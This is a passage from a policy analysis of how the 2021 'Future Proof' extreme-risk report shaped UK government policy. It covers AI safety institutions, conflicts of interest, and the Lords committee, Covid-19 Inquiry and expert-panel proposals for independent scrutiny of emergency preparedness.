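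"Future Proof" also asked for a full review of how to protect the electrical grid from solar storms, cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses. A long failure would stop water supplies and communications and could, in the worst case, cause nuclear reactors to melt down. The switch to renewable energy offered a chance to rebuild the grid with better protection. The report did not estimate the cost of the review, and it already recommended some specific measures, including a national network of small local grids that could keep running in a blackout.

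Ord and colleagues wanted countries to commit to spending a fixed share of national income on extreme risks, as NATO members do for defence. They also supported the barrister Guglielmo Verdirame's proposal for a Treaty on Risks to the Future of Humanity, backed by United Nations Security Council resolutions. The UK would have started by recruiting allies such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand.

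No such treaty exists. The nearest current effort is Burnham's plan for an agreement on AI when the UK leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its core principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is permanent human control over AI systems. The plan covers only AI rather than all extreme risks, but it includes the United States and China, which were not in the treaty's proposed first group of allies.

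### Evidence of the report's influence

The link between the report and these policies is mostly weak. Sunak's account of how the AI Security Institute began involves the heads of AI companies. *Future Proof* did not propose a government laboratory to test models before release. Ord and colleagues wanted action by mid-2022, but the large sums came later, after ChatGPT had made AI a major public issue.

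The report more plausibly influenced the 2021 National AI Strategy. The strategy came out less than four months after the report urged the government to include extreme risks in it, and it mentioned the report's main long-term worry about AI. But other researchers shared that worry, and we can't tell from the timing alone whose arguments reached the officials who wrote the strategy.

The evidence is firmer that people connected with the report gained influence. Jade Leung, one of three contributors to its AI section, was at the time a policy adviser at OpenAI and a board member of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. By May 2026 Leung was AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the government's main response to one of the report's two chief concerns. Leung's experience at OpenAI could explain those appointments without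 the report, but it is reasonable to think that Leung brought some of the report's ideas into government.

Moves between AI companies and government have drawn criticism. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds AI research with public money. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards were in place (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford did not help write "Future Proof", but the concern applies to any small group whose members advise the government, work for AI companies and oversee public bodies.

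The usual defence of hiring from AI companies is that few people outside them understand the most advanced models, so a government that refused to do so would have to trust the companies' own tests. Ian Hogarth, the AI Security Institute's chair, had invested early in Anthropic and sold the stake after joining. Many of the institute's staff have turned down far higher pay in the industry. The sale and the lower pay are good answers to the charge of personal gain, but people from the same circle may still share the same blind spots. The National Extreme Risks Institute would have faced that problem too, since it would have recruited from the small field that designed it.

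## Did the government create an independent body to check its preparations?

The government has not created one. A House of Lords committee recommended an independent body in 2021, and the chair of the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended one again in 2024. Ministers agreed both times that they needed more outside challenge, but chose instead to strengthen the Cabinet Office and have it arrange panels of outside experts. By April 2026 they had tried the panels once, in a pilot.

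### The Lords committee's plan

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which had taken evidence from Ord and Hilton, published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 3 December 2021, six months after *Future Proof*. The report describes a national risk assessment that officials wrote largely in private. Nine expert groups examined some of the risks, but it was hard to find out who their members were. The Natural Hazards Partnership, a group of public bodies that checked parts of the assessment, could not review all of it because some of its members lacked security clearance. The committee read the less secret of the assessment's two versions and thought much of it could safely be made public.

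Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the committee that finding a way to add independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round". Outside experts reviewed the assessment in 2021, but this evidence suggests their review was weaker than the published description implied.

The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, a public body outside any department, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. It would set standards for resilience, audit the country's preparations and publish its own analysis, with advice from a standing council of experts. It would also keep a digital library of lessons from past emergencies and exercises, open to officials, local responders and parliamentarians.

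This Office would have combined the second and third lines of defence in Ord's plan, and it would have covered all national risks, not only extreme ones. Many regulators both set standards and check whether people meet them, so combining the two lines is less of a problem than it sounds. The bigger difference is that Ord wanted a Chief Risk Officer inside government who could assign a risk to a minister and demand a plan, while the committee's officer would have judged the results from outside government. This would have made the officer more independent, but it would have left nobody inside government responsible for getting a bad plan fixed.

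It is hard to tell how much the committee took from Ord. Lord Rees of the Cambridge centre was a member, but the passage leading up to the recommendation cites other witnesses. Ord had proposed a Deputy National Security Adviser in his evidence, whereas the committee wanted a Chief Risk Officer, a title it could easily have taken from business.

One witness it did cite, the former Cabinet Office minister Oliver Letwin, wanted an independent public body with a basis in law, which would keep the subject in the news and report every year on whether the government had followed its advice. Others had suggested a minister for resilience. Letwin replied that such a minister would be "starved of funds", because they would lack the rank to make the prime minister and the chancellor spend money on something that wasn't happening.

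The committee shared that concern, but it also applies to the Office the committee proposed, which would have had no more control over spending than a weak minister. The Office could, however, have criticised the government in public, which a minister can't easily do. The committee's recommendation doesn't mention a basis in law, so a later government might have found the Office fairly easy to close.

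Ministers agreed in principle in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (17 March 2022), but put off a decision until two reviews had reported. They were concerned that a new body might weaken the accountability of the people who manage risks.

This objection has some merit, because a department that expects an outsider to catch its mistakes may check its own work less carefully, and after a disaster each could blame the other. But the objection assumes that accountability was already strong, and the Lords had heard that it was not. Hargreaves was only "pretty sure" that departments showed their final assessments to their secretaries of state. The government had also suspended the ministerial committee on threats and hazards in July 2019, months before the pandemic. The National Audit Office has long examined departments' spending while leaving them responsible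 for it. An auditor that published its findings would probably have made ministers more answerable for their plans.

### Changes inside the government

While the decision was pending, the government reorganised its own staff. It appointed a head of the risk profession for the civil service. The Cabinet Office replaced its Civil Contingencies Secretariat with a Resilience Directorate for long-term preparation and a COBR Unit for crises (COBR is the government's emergency committee). A new Head of Resilience took charge of coordination. In December 2022 the government published its Resilience Framework, promising a yearly statement to Parliament on risk. The deputy prime minister gave the first a year later.

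The Head of Resilience is the closest role to Ord's Chief Risk Officer, but the match is weak. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1 Report* (2025), the job is to "drive collaboration and coordination". The Head chairs a monthly meeting of directors, who rank well below the permanent secretaries in charge of departments.

The two teams merged into a single COBR Directorate in 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Hargreaves appeared before another Lords committee the following July. The witness list in the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) lists Hargreaves as director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the same job as in 2020.

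The National Security Risk Assessment changed more. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed its method in 2021, and the government has since made several reforms:

- Officials now update the assessment several times a year.
- It looks two to five years ahead, which roughly restores the horizon that it had before 2019.
- Since 2023 it has included an analysis of how one emergency could cause or worsen another.
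- Departments have to consider several scenarios for each risk, though the reasonable worst case remains the benchmark for planning.

The government now assesses slower dangers separately, as "chronic risks", which wear down the economy, society or national security over time. Its first public analysis of them, in July 2025, listed 26 under seven themes, including biosecurity and technology. This largely addresses Hilton's complaint that the assessment left out slow-moving risks.

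The government mostly treats AI as a long-term risk. In the July 2026 progress report, the Cabinet Office listed AI among the country's longer-term challenges and named the dangers as lost jobs, falling social trust, cyberattacks and deepfakes. That passage doesn't mention losing control of AI systems, which the AI Security Institute's directors warned the prime minister about four months later. An independent assessor might have pointed out this omission.

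The government also promised that by 2026 it would pilot a method that rates the country's readiness for a risk instead of the risk's likelihood. The method is similar to the vulnerability assessments that Ord and colleagues wanted, but the government credits the idea to the Royal Academy of Engineering.

Outside experts now also have a more formal role in the risk assessment. The Cabinet Office planned eight permanent advisory groups, each with an independent chair, and had set up five by June 2025. Alliance Manchester Business School's *Resilience expert appointed to chair Cabinet Office committee* reports that Professor Shaw, the new chair of the group on human welfare, had already advised the Cabinet Office on risks to society. That experience is useful, but a department that picks its critics from its former advisers may hear little that is new. The groups review the assessment of risks,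 so they do little about the older problem that nobody outside checked departments' plans.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry

On 18 July 2024, the public inquiry into the pandemic, led by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, published its first report, which covered how well the UK had prepared. Its tenth and last recommendation was to set up an independent body, by law, for "whole-system civil emergencies", meaning those that affect every part of government and society. The body would advise the UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, assess their plans, and recommend what capabilities they needed. It would also consult charities and local health directors on how to protect vulnerable people. Hallett wanted a temporary version within a year, before Parliament had passed the law.

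Hallett's body and the National Extreme Risks Institute overlap heavily. Hallett's body had a firmer legal basis, but the institute would also have looked for dangers that no minister was responsible for.

Hallett's ninth recommendation was that governments use red teams from outside the civil service to challenge their plans and the evidence behind them. *Future Proof* had proposed a similar but dedicated red team, which would run scenario exercises and cost £800,000 a year. A permanent team would learn how departments work and could return to check whether they had fixed faults. But outsiders brought in for one job have less reason to protect their relationships with officials, which is probably why Hallett insisted on them.

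The government replied on 16 January 2025. The Cabinet Office agreed that red teams were effective and pointed to a Ministry of Defence team that encourages their use across government. It added that more than 680 civil servants had taken a crisis management course that covered red teaming. Training officials to question their own assumptions is worthwhile, but Hallett had asked for outsiders to question them.

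The government accepted that independent advice and assessment was "an essential component" of the system, but said that it would "spend further time working on the appropriate solution". It stressed that it would always remain accountable for decisions on policy and resources. This was a weak objection, because Hallett's proposed body would only have made recommendations. A Conservative government had made a similar point about accountability in 2022, and this was a Labour government, which suggests that the reluctance had more to do with how governments see outside auditors than with either party's policies.

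The trade press took the reply as a refusal. Hallett had called the independent body the "most important" of the ten recommendations. Markson (2025) wrote in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers had "swerved" it.

Hallett also complained of "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action" in a letter to the responsible minister on 19 March 2025 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). She wrote that the UK's systems had failed in large part because there was "no single, permanent and overarching body" to advise governments and assess their plans.

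The history of pandemic planning only partly supports this strong causal claim. Planners had known for years that a much deadlier disease was possible and had set it aside as too hard to prepare for, so they did not lack the information. An independent body could have told Parliament and the public what they had decided, but it is impossible to know whether ministers would then have paid for better plans.

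### Expert panels instead

In the summer of 2025, the government decided that a new statutory body was unnecessary. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), it agreed that it needed more independent scrutiny to bring in new ideas and reduce groupthink, which was also Ord and colleagues' reason for proposing the institute. But it argued that the National Audit Office, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the advisory groups on the risk assessment already provided scrutiny, and that expert panels could provide the rest. The Resilience Action Plan, published on 8 July 2025, also included a promise to use expert panels.

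The UK Resilience Academy, a government training centre, would convene the panels. Each panel would examine one of the most serious risks in the classified assessment, read the plans for it and interview the officials in charge. It would then send recommendations to the Cabinet Office and the lead department. The government promised to publish the panels' conclusions with an account of what it had done about them, except where the material was secret. The chairs would come from outside government. The Cabinet Office minister Oppong-Asare (2025), in *Emergencies*, told Parliament that September that the experts would too.

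| | Proposed institute | Lords committee's Office | Inquiry's body | Expert panels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks covered | Extreme risks | All national risks | Whole-system emergencies | Whole-system risks in the NSRA |
| Form | Permanent public body | Public body outside departments | Independent body set up by law | Panels that the UK Resilience Academy convenes |
| Checks plans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, one risk at a time |
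| Looks for risks missing from the NSRA | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | No |

Officials have good reason to hand over their plans to the panels and answer their questions, because the Cabinet Office commissions the reviews. This gives the panels a practical advantage over the institute, which would have had no legal right to documents under either version of Ord's proposal. The promise to publish a response to each review is also valuable, because it lets Parliament see which advice ministers rejected.

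The panels' weak point is their independence. An Academy official told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, which was appointed to study the country's preparations, that the Academy is "run for and on behalf of" the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office also helps to lead the planning for these risks, so it will be arranging reviews of its own work. A panel may contain excellent, outspoken people, but it has no staff to return two years later and check what happened, and it can't decide to examine a danger that officials have left off their list. Temporary panels of independent experts can do a good audit when invited, but a permanent body could keep up pressure after ministers had lost interest.

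The new plan for red teams has a similar weakness. The Cabinet Office intended to try them out in autumn 2025, as part of a wider review of how well the government could respond to emergencies. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, would then lead a larger red-team service from autumn 2026. The Cabinet Office and departments would call on it case by case. A department with a poor plan has the least reason to ask for a red team, so the service's usefulness depends heavily on how often the Cabinet Office sends one in without being asked.

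### The position in late 2026

The panels were due to start work in April 2026. That month, an MP or peer asked which plans the Academy had scrutinised in the past year. Jarvis (2026), the security minister, replied in *UK Resilience Academy* that a pilot had taken place in December 2025 and that its lessons would help refine the process before the full programme began. Jarvis did not name any plan. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) confirms that Scotland took part in the pilot, and that outside experts carried out a structured review and wrote a report with recommendations. The UK therefore has a method of scrutiny that has been used in a pilot, which it did not have in 2021. But Hallett had wanted a temporary body to be at work by July 2025.

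The Inquiry's second report, in November 2025, moved on to the decisions that governments took during the pandemic. In March 2026 the UK Government responded to the report's 19 recommendations and promised to track progress on a public dashboard. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), the page that hosts the dashboard, records a redesign on 27 November 2026. A dashboard makes missed deadlines easier to notice, but the government is reporting on its own progress.

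Parliament is still pressing for change, though with a different emphasis. In *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee found that the government "appears complacent" and that the UK is underprepared. It counted dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in their titles, most of which don't connect with the others. It also thought existing plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time and would fail if several struck together.

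The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) calls for a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, with a Chief Resilience Officer at the rank of permanent secretary. This is the committee's main remedy for weak leadership, and Letwin had dismissed it five years earlier. The officer would outrank the present Head of Resilience, which is a real improvement, and would come much closer to the second line of defence in Ord's plan. But the minister would still have to ask the chancellor for money, and both posts would be inside the government whose preparations need checking.

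An independent body with legal powers would need an Act of Parliament. The next obvious opportunity is the 2027 review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergency planning. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2026) invited views on the law until 5 October 2026, ahead of the review.
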